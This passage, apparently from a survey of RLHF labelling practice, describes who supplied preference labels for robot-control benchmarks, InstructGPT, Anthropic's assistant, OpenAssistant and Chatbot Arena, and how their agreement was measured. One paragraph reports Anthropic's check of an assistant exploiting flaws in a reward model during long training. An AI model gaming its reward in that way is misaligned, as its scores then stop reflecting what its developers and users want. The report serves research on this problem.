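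Scripted teachers still became very common. They were cheap, and they let two teams compare their methods without wondering whether one had better participants. But a scripted teacher needs a known reward, so it can replace people only on tasks that don't strictly need human labels. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, and it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for a backflip.

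Some researchers make their scripted teachers imperfect. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, generated 100 scripted annotators for each task. Each has random settings for how erratic its choices are, how little weight it gives to the early part of a clip, how often it reverses its answer (up to 20% of the time), and how small a difference counts as a tie. All 100 calculate their answers from the same true reward, which lets Xue and colleagues check the trained agent against it. The annotators therefore differ only in how badly they measure one shared goal, although the paper's title refers to diverse human preferences. They also can't misunderstand the instructions or lose interest after 300 clips. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kim and colleagues, who compared small batches of expert labels with scripted ones and found that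 the two often disagreed.

### How Uni-RLHF collected its labels

Yuan and colleagues wanted to reproduce the cheap, non-expert labelling that a company might buy. Their workers were aged 18 to 45, came from many professions and academic backgrounds, and had no research experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. In describing the workflow, the researchers say only that they assembled a team, and mention no platform, advertisement or entrance test. It is unclear whether the call was open or whether they turned anybody away.

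The instructions were much longer than the ones contractors read in 2017. For a simulated walking robot, workers learned that the goal was to move as far to the right as possible while using little energy. A robot that was slipping, about to fall or walking on one leg counted as worse than one walking normally, even if it had gone further. If both walked normally, the one that had gone further was better, and workers could call a tie if the rules didn't favour either robot. The researchers also labelled five example pairs for each task and explained their reasoning in detail. For the five Atari games, they asked workers to play for at least ten minutes before labelling, although the instructions only recommended it.

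In Coyne's terms, these workers were extending the researchers' judgement, so they were supposed to rate a one-legged hop lower even if they liked it.

Yuan and colleagues then filtered the answers by including a small set of pairs that experts had already labelled and discarding workers' labels that fell below a chosen level of accuracy. (Filters like this can also remove minority views, which a later section discusses.) They also checked labels during collection and improved the task descriptions when they found problems.

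The finished collection has 2,000 comparisons for each of 29 tasks, or 58,000 in all, which is nearly 600 per worker if everyone did an equal share. For the remaining task, which used a simulated walking figure, workers judged 4,000 pairs on five qualities, such as speed and length of stride.

The researchers tested the procedure on a driving task in which a car turns left at a junction. Experts labelled 300 clips. Five crowdworkers then labelled 100 each under three conditions: with the task description alone, with the five worked examples added, and with the filters as well. Agreement with the experts improved with each condition, reaching 98% in the last. Yuan and colleagues give no exact figures for the first two conditions, but they describe each improvement as significant.

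The 98% figure applies to only one of the 30 tasks, and its rules were unusually clear. Annotators were to prefer the car that reached the finish, then the one that stayed on the road without crashing, then the faster one. Two people applying these rules will seldom disagree, but agreement could easily be lower on whether a robot is walking abnormally. The filter also raises the figure by removing labels that conflict with the experts'.

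### Agents trained on crowd labels and on scripted labels

To test the labels, Yuan and colleagues trained a reward model on them and used it to score every moment in a fixed set of recorded behaviour. An agent then learned from the scored recordings without practising in the simulator. They repeated this with scripted labels and with the hand-written reward for each task. The table gives results for the most consistent of their three learning algorithms. The robot scores use their simplest reward model and a scale where 0 is random movement and 100 is expert performance.

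| Tasks | Hand-written reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, hopping and running robots (9 datasets) | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (6 datasets) | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand with a pen, door or hammer (9 datasets) | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving (3 scenarios), share of trips completed | 70% | 63% | 71% |

On the robot tasks, agents trained on crowd labels did almost as well as those trained on scripted ones. Nearly all of the four-point gap for the robot hand comes from a single hammering dataset, where the three runs with crowd labels varied widely. The scripted labels also had an advantage, as they did over Yu and colleagues' campus volunteers, because they came from the same reward that measured success. If workers marked down a fast robot for limping, as instructed, the resulting agent might walk better but score lower.

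The choice of algorithm and reward model sometimes mattered far more than whether the labels came from crowd workers or a script. With another of the three algorithms, agents trained on crowd labels for the walking, hopping and running robots averaged 51.9 with the simplest reward model and 71.8 with a more elaborate one. Agents trained on scripted labels averaged 74.8 with the simplest model and 63.3 with the more elaborate one. A researcher who had tried only one of these reward models could have concluded that crowd labels were much worse than scripted ones, or clearly better, depending on the model.

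In all five Atari games, crowd labels led to higher average scores than scripted labels. Yuan and colleagues call this advantage consistent, but in three of the games the gap was much smaller than the variation between runs. The difference was most striking in Breakout, where agents scored 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with scripted ones, compared with 79.9 when they learned from the game's own points.

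One possible reason is that the player scores no points in many two-second clips of Breakout. Christiano and colleagues noted that their scripted teacher scored the pair as a tie whenever neither clip earned reward, but a person who has played the game can see that the player in one clip is about to miss the ball.

The driving tasks give a fairer comparison, because success means reaching the goal, whichever reward the car learned from. The hand-written reward had eight parts, ranging from 20 points for arriving to minus 40 for a collision, and the researchers had revised it many times. Crowd labels matched it on average, mainly because they did better on the left turn, with a success rate of 70% against 53%. They did worse on a straight road with ordinary traffic, with 62% against 71%. In one left turn, the car trained on the hand-written reward hit the vehicle in front, while the car trained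 on crowd labels stopped and waited for it.

For the simulated walking figure, one of the five qualities was how human the movement looked. Nobody has a formula for that, so it is a good use of preference labels. Yuan and colleagues generated walks at three levels of human likeness and asked five people to pick the most and least human. All five picked the intended clip as the most human, and four picked the intended clip as the least. With only five judges and three clips, this is more of a demonstration than a measurement.

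### Do the labels mix several patterns of preference?

Zhou and Biyik (2026) later reused the Uni-RLHF crowd labels in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They tested a method for learning a reward model from very few labels by asking about the most informative pairs. In their main experiments, the method learned well from only 68 scripted labels. On the crowd labels, neither it nor four existing methods predicted people's preferences well, and choosing the pairs carefully worked no better than choosing them at random.

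Zhou and Biyik attribute this to a mixture of preference patterns, which a single reward function can't fit. They did not test this conjecture, for example by fitting separate reward models to different groups of workers. They call it the likely cause in the appendix that reports the experiment but state it as fact in the main text.

The result has other possible explanations. Zhou and Biyik generated their scripted labels with the Bradley–Terry formula, which their reward models also assume, so those labels were bound to be easier to fit than a real person's. Even one perfectly consistent worker's labels might be hard to fit, because the instructions say a limping robot loses however far it has gone, whereas the reward model adds up scores for separate moments. Carelessness would also lower the fit. Workers may still have had different preferences, since they may have disagreed about what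 counts as limping, but the instructions left little room for personal taste.

Separating these explanations would require several workers' answers to the same pairs and a record of who gave each answer. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) note in *Crowd-PrefRL* that public preference datasets typically lack this combination, which their own method requires.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

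Crowd-PrefRL estimates how reliable each participant is from how often they agree with the others, using a technique that Parisi and colleagues published in 2014. The idea is that careful people tend to agree because they all respond to the same facts, whereas someone who guesses agrees with any other participant about half the time.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla compare the same 1,000 pairs of clips, and that nobody knows the right answers. Let *p* be the unknown probability that a participant is right, and define a reliability score *s* = 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Two participants, *i* and *j*, agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, their rate of agreement is:

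$$a_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1 - p_i)(1 - p_j)$$

Rearranging this gives a simpler relation:

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = s_i s_j$$

The researchers can count the left side, and the right side contains only the scores they want. Suppose the counts are as follows.

| Participants | Pairs of clips they agree on | *a* | 2*a* − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 680 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Ana and Carla | 590 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
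| Ben and Carla | 540 | 0.54 | 0.08 |

Multiplying the two figures that involve Ana and dividing by the third cancels out Ben and Carla:

$$s_{\text{Ana}}^2 = \frac{0.36 \times 0.18}{0.08} = 0.81$$

Ana's score is therefore 0.9. Ben's is 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.4, and Carla's is 0.18 / 0.9 = 0.2. Converted back to probabilities, Ana is right 95% of the time, Ben 70% and Carla 60%. (Scores of −0.9, −0.4 and −0.2 would fit the counts equally well, and would mean that all three are usually wrong. Chhan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that most of the crowd share one idea of good behaviour, even if they judge it imperfectly.)

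The scores can then serve as weights in a vote. If Ana picks clip A while Ben and Carla pick clip B, the total is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, so A wins, although a simple majority vote would choose B. Over many pairs, a majority vote among these three would be right about 86% of the time, compared with 95% for the weighted vote, because in a crowd this small the weighted vote always matches Ana's choice.

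A larger crowd has many more agreement figures than participants, and in real data the figures are never exactly consistent with each other. Chhan and colleagues put them in a square table, the covariance matrix, and calculate its leading eigenvector, which is roughly the list of weights whose products come closest to reproducing the table. They then train a reward model on the weighted verdicts.

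So far, Chhan and colleagues have tested this only on simulated participants. They generated random crowds of 7, 11 and 15, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote was more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points, and it nearly always beat the best individual. It helped most when some participants were much less reliable than others.

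The researchers also trained agents on labels from two crowds of 15. For one crowd, the weighted vote was about four points more accurate than the majority vote, and agents trained on it did better in all three robot tasks. For the other, the two votes were about equally accurate, and the agents' results were closer together.

### Shared mistakes and shared views

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if participants' errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake on a pair doesn't make another's more likely. If participants tend to make the same mistakes, some of their agreement comes from shared errors, and the calculation wrongly counts it as accuracy.

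Suppose Ben and Carla both tend to favour the faster robot, even when it is about to fall. They are still right on 70% and 60% of pairs, but they now agree with each other on 700 pairs instead of 540. Their agreement with Ana is unchanged. The same calculation now estimates Ana's accuracy at 70%, Ben's at 95% and Carla's at 72%, so Ana's and Ben's estimates have swapped. The weighted vote follows Ben and is right on only 70% of pairs, whereas a simple majority would be right on 78.5%.

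Real participants can make the same mistakes for many reasons. They watch the same video from the same camera angle, and in Uni-RLHF they studied the same worked examples, so one badly chosen example could have misled all of them. Chhan and colleagues' simulated participants were all less accurate on close comparisons, but the program drew each participant's errors separately, so no group of them could misread an instruction in the same way. The simulations therefore provide little evidence of how well the method would work with a real crowd.

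The same weights can help researchers look for a group whose preferences differ from the majority's. Members of such a group agree with one another and often disagree with everyone else, so their weights separate from the rest and may fall below zero. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 participants judging a hopping robot, 11 of whom preferred fast forward movement and 4 high jumps. When the clips came from early in the robot's training, the weights split into two groups at about zero.

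They repeated this with 110 participants who wanted speed and 40 who wanted height. A standard clustering method found both groups without being given the number of groups. A separate weighted vote within each group then recovered the majority's preferences without error and the minority's with an error rate of about 1%.

The groups could no longer be told apart when the clips came from later in training. The robot had learned to satisfy both goals, so clips that showed faster movement also tended to show higher jumps, and both groups picked the same clips even though their goals had not changed. A search that finds no groups may therefore mean only that the researchers showed people clips on which the groups agreed.

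Finding a group of people who label alike also doesn't explain why they do. Four people who value height could produce the same labels as four who misunderstood the instructions in the same way, and researchers would have to ask them to find out which had happened.

Applying the method to a collection like Uni-RLHF would also take a lot of labeling, because the method currently requires every participant to label every pair. A crowd of 15 would have to give 30,000 labels to cover the 2,000 pairs in a single task.

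## Three language assistants: screened contractors, crowdworkers and volunteers

Who the participants are and what instructions they follow could matter more when they compare written answers than when they compare robot clips. People usually agree on what success looks like in a robot clip, but to compare written answers they have to weigh accuracy against tone, length and possible harm, often on subjects they know little about. The developers of three early language assistants published unusually full accounts of who did this work. OpenAI hired contractors who had passed a test, Anthropic relied mainly on lightly vetted crowdworkers, and OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, took contributions through a public website.

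These accounts date from 2022 and 2023, and the assistants are long obsolete. The two companies may well recruit differently now, but they have since published much less about their recruitment.

### InstructGPT's contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model that only continued a piece of text, into InstructGPT, a model trained to do what the user asks. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data.

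Contractors would see some sensitive requests, so the researchers screened candidates first. Candidates flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, ranked several answers to the same request, and wrote answers to delicate requests. The researchers had done the flagging and ranking themselves, and they looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75% of the time on each task. They scored the written answers from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of about 6. They treated these cut-offs as flexible and made the final choice by judgement.

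The researchers also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech about. OpenAI could not legally pick contractors by demographic group, so this question was an indirect way to assemble a varied team. The question conflicts to some extent with the rest of the test, because candidates whose communities had a different sense of what is offensive would tend to disagree with the researchers' flags and score badly. In Coyne's terms, the test as a whole is suited to choosing contractors whose job is to extend the designers' judgement.

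The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each request. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so about 33,000 requests produced several hundred thousand comparisons for the reward model. To save money, the researchers usually had only one contractor rank each set. They concede that this hides cases where contractors would have disagreed.

Only 19 contractors, about half the team, answered a voluntary survey about themselves, and little is known outside OpenAI about the rest. Fourteen respondents were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 17 had a degree. Men and women responded in about equal numbers. The percentages for nationality correspond to four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. In a separate question, 53% of respondents gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. *Decoding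 Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what AI companies have published about their training, misreports this as the share of contractors in Southeast Asia.

### Testing on contractors left out of training

Ouyang and colleagues tested in two ways whether their results depended on the particular people who had supplied the labels.

The researchers divided their contractors into five groups, then trained reward models on the labels of four groups and tested them on the fifth. They repeated this with each group left out in turn, using three random starting points. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% (± 0.4) of the choices of contractors whose labels were used in training, and 69.6% (± 0.9) of the choices of contractors whose labels were left out.

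Neither figure looks high, but the contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, and no model can correctly predict both sides of a disagreement. The best possible score depends on how the disagreement is spread:

- Suppose that on every pair, 84% of contractors favour one answer and 16% the other. Two contractors then agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), and a perfect model, which always predicts the popular choice, scores 84%.
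- Suppose instead that contractors are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. They again agree about 73% of the time, but a perfect model also scores only about 73%.

A perfect model would therefore score between 73% and 84%, so 69.6% is a respectable result. Accuracy fell by less than three points on unfamiliar contractors, which suggests that the reward model had mostly learned standards the contractors shared, and only a little about individual quirks.

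The test can't show whether people outside the team hold those standards too. The contractors in the fifth group had passed the same screening as the others, read the same instructions and asked the same researchers questions in a shared chat room. A habit shared by the whole team would appear in all five groups, so leaving one out would not reveal it.

InstructGPT's hedging is probably an example. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged like this partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. The contractors in the fifth group had received the same instruction, so a reward model that scored hedging too highly would have predicted their choices well.

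A harder version of the test would leave out everyone from one country or age band. Each left-out group would have been tiny, though, because there were about 40 contractors and fewer than half of them answered the survey.

For the other test, the researchers hired a second team through the same two channels, without the screening test, and used none of its labels for training. This team preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly as the original contractors did. This is better evidence than the five-group test in one respect, because the second team had not been selected for agreeing with OpenAI. But the comparison was also much easier, because GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task at all. When a user asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced a list of other story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story. People with very different tastes would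 prefer the story, so their agreement is weak evidence of how they would choose between two competent answers to a question about divorce. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and ask for more work on broader groups of users and on questions people disagree about.

Members of the unscreened team agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the screened contractors. This doesn't show that screening was pointless, because the two teams may have judged different answers, and agreement rises when one answer is plainly better. Screening also tested for agreement with the researchers and alertness to offensive text, which this figure doesn't measure.

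The recruitment of OpenAI's customers also shaped InstructGPT, because most of the requests that contractors judged came from them. For most of the project, the company admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which tilted the group towards OpenAI's networks. Even a perfectly representative team of contractors would have been ranking answers mostly to this group's requests.

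### Anthropic's prolific crowdworkers

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected their labels during live conversations. A crowdworker typed a message, saw two replies from the model, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from that reply. In a second task, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The finished dataset contains about 162,000 comparisons.

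Most of the crowdworkers came from Mechanical Turk, lived in the United States and held the Masters qualification that the GEAR researchers also required. Others were hired through Upwork. The researchers briefly tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workforce and thought the quality was considerably lower, but they based this on spot-checks rather than a systematic study.

The researchers chose crowdworkers by their writing and did not test their labels. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge replies well, and writing was easier to check. About 20 crowdworkers had supplied roughly 80% of the data, so the researchers read samples of their conversations and kept those who wrote with sophistication and variety. These workers and the Upwork recruits formed a group of around 30 regulars, about half from Mechanical Turk and half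 from Upwork. Other Mechanical Turk workers contributed occasionally, mostly to the task of provoking harmful replies.

The researchers' later experience gives little support to the guess about good writers, though the guess was reasonable. They asked crowdworkers to review each other's conversations, and how well a worker reviewed matched poorly with the researchers' impressions of how well that worker conversed. This is weak evidence either way, because the reviews were unreliable.

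The method of payment had a large effect on whose judgements made up the data. Bai and colleagues aimed to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage, but Mechanical Turk pays by the task while Upwork allows payment by the hour. Among the regular workers, those from Mechanical Turk worked faster and took on more tasks, and they usually supplied 80% to 85% of each week's comparisons. The two groups were about the same size, so the average Mechanical Turk worker supplied roughly four to six times as many comparisons as the average Upwork worker.

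The researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the light vetting. A crowd's combined judgment is reliable when many people make different mistakes that cancel out, but the regular workers were fewer and less independent than the phrase suggests. If 20 people supplied 80% of the data, each supplied about 4% on average, or some 6,500 comparisons if that share held throughout. The regulars also talked to the researchers daily in a shared chat channel, where they discussed difficult cases, and they had detailed written advice, such as never to reward a reply for inventing a fact.

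The researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which they call poor. Because the sample was small, the true rate could be about five percentage points higher or lower. Conversation may also be a hard test of agreement, because choosing between two replies gets harder as the discussion becomes more sophisticated. Crowdworkers who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores for that reason.

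The largest reward model trained on these labels still agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This can happen because individual lapses tend to average out over many thousands of labels. The model also chose the better answer 86% of the time on a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another laboratory had reported that people averaged 75%.

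Its most confident mistakes suggest a lapse that the crowdworkers had in common. In all three, the model preferred a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. One misleading answer got the number of electors in American presidential elections wrong. The researchers had not expected crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. (Bai and colleagues offer another possible reason, which is that a person had written the misleading answers, and the reward model had learned only from text written by language models.)

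The researchers also checked whether an assistant could exploit flaws in a reward model. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained the assistant to score highly on one of them. The two reward models gave the assistant similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other. This shows a risk of training for too long, but it doesn't test how the assistant would suit new people, because the researchers divided the data instead of the workforce, and prolific crowdworkers presumably contributed to both halves. Bai and colleagues expect the reward model's scores to predict users' choices only if those users are "well-represented by our crowdworker distribution".

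Anthropic's demographic survey of the crowdworkers, as summarised by Chalkidis, found that 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, more than 70% had a degree, and 10% identified as LGBTQ+. The numbers of men and women were almost equal. The survey went to both regular and occasional workers, so it may poorly represent the 20 or so people who supplied most of the labels.

### OpenAssistant's volunteers

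OpenAssistant had the most open recruitment of the three. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers contributed through a public website. They wrote requests, replied in the role of the assistant, rated messages and ranked competing replies. The organisers released the resulting 161,443 messages, in 35 languages, and 461,292 quality ratings for anyone to use.

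The organisers describe no entrance test, so recruitment was non-selective, but they kept some control over the data by checking contributions afterwards. They removed messages that several volunteers had marked as spam, and moderators reviewed messages with other flags, such as hate speech. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", a list of the people who had drawn the most complaints. The organisers banned anyone they caught pasting in answers from ChatGPT.

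The ranking of languages in the dataset reflects who heard about the open call more than how many people speak each language. English dominated because the project grew out of an English-speaking community of open-source programmers. Spanish came second, although far more people speak Mandarin, because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had publicised the project. New volunteers also arrived in large numbers when videos about it appeared on YouTube.

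A small number of enthusiasts did a large share of the work on OpenAssistant. The website encouraged this with points, levels and daily, weekly and monthly leaderboards. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the most active volunteers' values and interests are probably over-represented. A few people also did much of the work on Anthropic's project, though OpenAssistant had hundreds of times as many participants.

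The organisers surveyed volunteers through an announcement in the project's Discord chat group and received 270 answers. Of the respondents, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. They varied more in education and in their knowledge of AI. Kilcher and colleagues apply the figures for sex and age to the project's annotators in general, but the respondents were only 2% of the volunteers, and active members of the Discord group were more likely to see the survey and answer it. This bias may matter less if the keenest volunteers both answered the survey and supplied most of the data, because the survey could then describe the person behind a typical label better than it describes a typical volunteer.

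Although the public could join, the organisers still decided what counted as a good answer. In the guidelines, they told volunteers to rank replies by accuracy, helpfulness and adherence to the project's rules, and specifically not by personal beliefs. For example, volunteers were to mark down a reply that lacked proper warnings.

### From volunteers' rankings to a public reward model

OpenAssistant usually had at least three volunteers rank each set of replies, so the organisers had to combine rankings that might conflict. They used a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. Suppose two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and a third ranks them B, A, C. The method counts the votes for each pair:

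| Pair | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against C | 3 to 0 | A ahead of C |
| B against C | 3 to 0 | B ahead of C |
| A against B | 2 to 1 | A ahead of B |

The method accepts the strongest results first, which puts A and B ahead of C, and then accepts A ahead of B, so the combined ranking is A, B, C. Sometimes majorities form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method then skips any result that would complete the circle, so the ranking is always consistent.

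The organisers broke the combined ranking into pairs and trained reward models on them with the Bradley–Terry formula, as OpenAI had done. By then, A's narrow win over B looked the same as its unanimous win over C, as happens whenever developers keep only the majority's choice.

The reward models also had a weakness unrelated to who the volunteers were. They were trained on rankings of replies that other volunteers had written, but they had to score text from a language model, which may fail in ways that people don't. OpenAI's contractors had instead ranked answers written by OpenAI's own models. Kilcher and colleagues compared an assistant trained with a reward model to one trained only to imitate good replies. The first scored higher on two of four standard tests and lower on the other two. They think the use of human-written replies in the rankings may partly explain why their gains were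 less consistent than OpenAI's.

They published the reward models along with the data, so other developers could use the volunteers' judgement without recruiting anyone. (A later section covers tests of the opinions that public reward models favour.)

### The three projects side by side

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Upwork and Scale AI | Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Public website |
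| Pay | Paid; 17 of 19 surveyed called it fair | Paid by task or hour, with a target well above California's minimum wage | Unpaid |
| Screening | Test of agreement with researchers, sensitivity and writing | Masters qualification on Mechanical Turk; spot-checks of writing | No entrance test described; moderation afterwards |
| Number | About 40 | About 30 regulars, plus occasional workers | More than 13,500 |
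| Known demographics | 19 replies: about half male, 14 under 35, 17 with degrees | In the US; 68% White, about half male, about 80% aged 45 or under | 270 replies: 89.1% male, median age 26 |
| Agreement | 72.6% between contractors | About 63% between crowdworkers and researchers | Not reported |

The figures in the last row measure different kinds of agreement, so they don't rank the three workforces. OpenAI's figure is how often two contractors agreed with each other, while Anthropic's is how often crowdworkers agreed with the people who had hired them. The material also differed. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to single requests, and Anthropic's crowdworkers chose between replies in the middle of conversations.

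Anthropic's 63% could also have more than one explanation. The crowdworkers might have shared the researchers' standards but applied them carelessly, in which case they would often have disagreed with one another too. Or they might have been perfectly consistent but had a different idea of a helpful reply in 37% of cases. A figure for agreement among the crowdworkers would help to distinguish between these explanations.

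OpenAssistant's much larger workforce is not evidence of better labels either. It published no agreement rate, so its volunteers' consistency cannot be compared with that of the other assistants' labelers, and a survey of 2% of the volunteers is weak evidence of whom they resembled. Its clearest advantage is that outsiders can inspect the conversations and rankings.

### What companies disclosed later

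Chalkidis read the public documents for six families of language models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, to find out how their developers hired, selected and trained participants. He found that companies generally explain the labelling task, such as whether people compare two answers or rank several, but say little about the people who do it.

Chalkidis found no further information from OpenAI about hiring or selection for GPT-4 and its successors up to GPT-5. Anthropic wrote in its Claude 3 documents that several outside platforms engage and manage its workers, who choose preferred answers, rate answers on various criteria and try to provoke unsafe behaviour. It made a similar statement for Claude 4 in May 2025. The passage that Chalkidis quotes does not specify how many workers there are, where they live or how the platforms choose them. Google wrote of its first Gemini model that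 it considered diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but it did not make clear whether these included preference labelling.

Companies have also replaced some human labels with labels from language models. Since Claude 2, Anthropic has made prominent use of a method in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles, and OpenAI added machine-generated comparisons to GPT-4's training data to discourage certain invented facts. People still did some of the labelling, but the public documents do not make clear how much, so readers can't tell how far a current assistant depends on human participants or who those participants are. Chalkidis worries that this lack of disclosure hides the workers' labour.

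The situation in 2026 appears similar, although the evidence is less direct. According to Lambert's account from that year, developers buy labels from professional vendors, and nobody releases an open model with all of its human preference data. This fits the pattern that Chalkidis found.

A company may have records that it has not published. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an assessment of research papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025, counts participants' age, gender or nationality as unreported if a paper gives no figures for them, without assuming that the researchers never collected them. Likewise, OpenAI or Anthropic may have repeated the test on left-out contractors many times since 2022, with larger and more varied groups, but outsiders cannot compare the results using the public documents that Chalkidis surveyed.

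## Chatbot Arena and HUMAINE: open voting and a stratified sample

OpenAssistant gave its volunteers guidelines on how to rank replies. Chatbot Arena, a public website that researchers from Berkeley and two other universities opened in April 2023, requires much less of its participants. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed language models and clicks on the better answer. The operators rank the models by these votes, and AI companies follow the ranking closely.

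In HUMAINE, a later project, researchers paid 23,404 people from chosen groups in the United States and Britain to make similar comparisons. They wanted to correct what they saw as faults in Arena's open call and recorded participants' ages, which Arena's public data omits.

### From votes to a ranking

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how voting works on the site. A visitor accepts terms that let the operators publish the data, then types any message. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side. The visitor can vote at once or continue the conversation with both models first. The vote can go to either model, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The operators don't define "better", because they thought it would be hard to hold so many people to one set of scoring rules.

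The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model gives a score to each answer, whereas Arena gives one score to each language model. It uses the scale familiar from chess, on which the predicted probability that model A beats model B is:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the time, and one that leads by 10 points wins about 51%. The formula has no term for who is voting, and neither does a reward model fitted to pooled labels.

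The project became a company, LMArena, in 2025. When it shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, it reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. By late June, it reported more than 10 million monthly users, with over 82 million votes and 700 million conversations to date. At most about one conversation in eight therefore ended in a vote, though the site also has a mode for chatting with a single model. Voters thus select themselves twice, first by visiting the site and then by choosing to vote.

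Visitors are unpaid but get free use of models they may otherwise have to pay for. Their votes have become valuable to Arena, which began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025 and reached annualised revenue of 100 million dollars within eight months. Investors had valued it at 1.7 billion dollars by January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026).

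### Who votes and what they ask

Chiang and colleagues expected most of their users to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. The users are hard to describe more precisely because the public log of votes includes a scrambled form of each voter's network address but not their age, sex or occupation.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes in this log, cast from about 492,000 addresses between May 2023 and August 2024. In the part it studied most closely, the most active 1% of addresses supplied 22% of the votes. The most active participants therefore had much less influence than at Anthropic, where about 20 crowdworkers supplied 80% of the data. The comparison is rough because people in an office may share one address and one person may use several.

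Visitors also choose the questions. Chiang and colleagues sorted the early prompts into 600 topics, from poetry to medical queries, and the largest made up only 1% of the total. The range is wide, but it reflects the visitors' interests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a user base that leans towards software developers. It cites one release of 33,000 conversations that had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

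The operators' decisions may also affect who uses the site. Chinese prompts made up 5% to 7% of the total in 2023 and 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a separate ranking for Chinese. By January 2025 their share was back down to 6.2%.

The mix of questions can change the scores even if all visitors judge answers in the same way. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2, a weaker model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations. If a site's visitors asked only these two kinds of question, and 80% were about games, GPT-4 would win 88% of the time, a lead of about 346 points. If 80% were about films, it would win 62% of the time, a lead of about 85 points. Even careful votes from programmers could badly mislead a developer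 who wanted to know how film fans would rate the two models.

Chiang and colleagues also checked the quality of the votes by asking Berkeley graduate students to judge a random sample of 160 battles (the site's term for comparisons), using a search engine to look up facts. The students spent three to five minutes on each battle. Visitors' votes agreed with an individual student's choice 73% to 83% of the time, while two students agreed with each other 79% of the time in one match-up and 90% in the other.

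The researchers attribute most of the gap to visitors who made mistakes or missed factual errors, which resembles Anthropic's experience with crowdworkers. These lapses consistently lowered the win rate of GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model in the test, which won 76% to 81% of the time with visitors but 83% to 89% with the students. The check suggests that visitors usually vote sensibly, but it can't show whether they share the public's tastes, since the students were probably much like the visitors.

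### Standards that rise over time

Voters on an open site that runs for years may become harder to please. Chen and colleagues tested this by following models that had not changed, such as dated versions that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised not to update. Visitors had compared fourteen pairs of these models often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen pairs, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

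A change in the pool of visitors can explain only part of this, because individual voters also became harsher. Among addresses recorded on the site over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by about 1.9 percentage points a month. Later newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues suggest that people had come to expect more as better models appeared.

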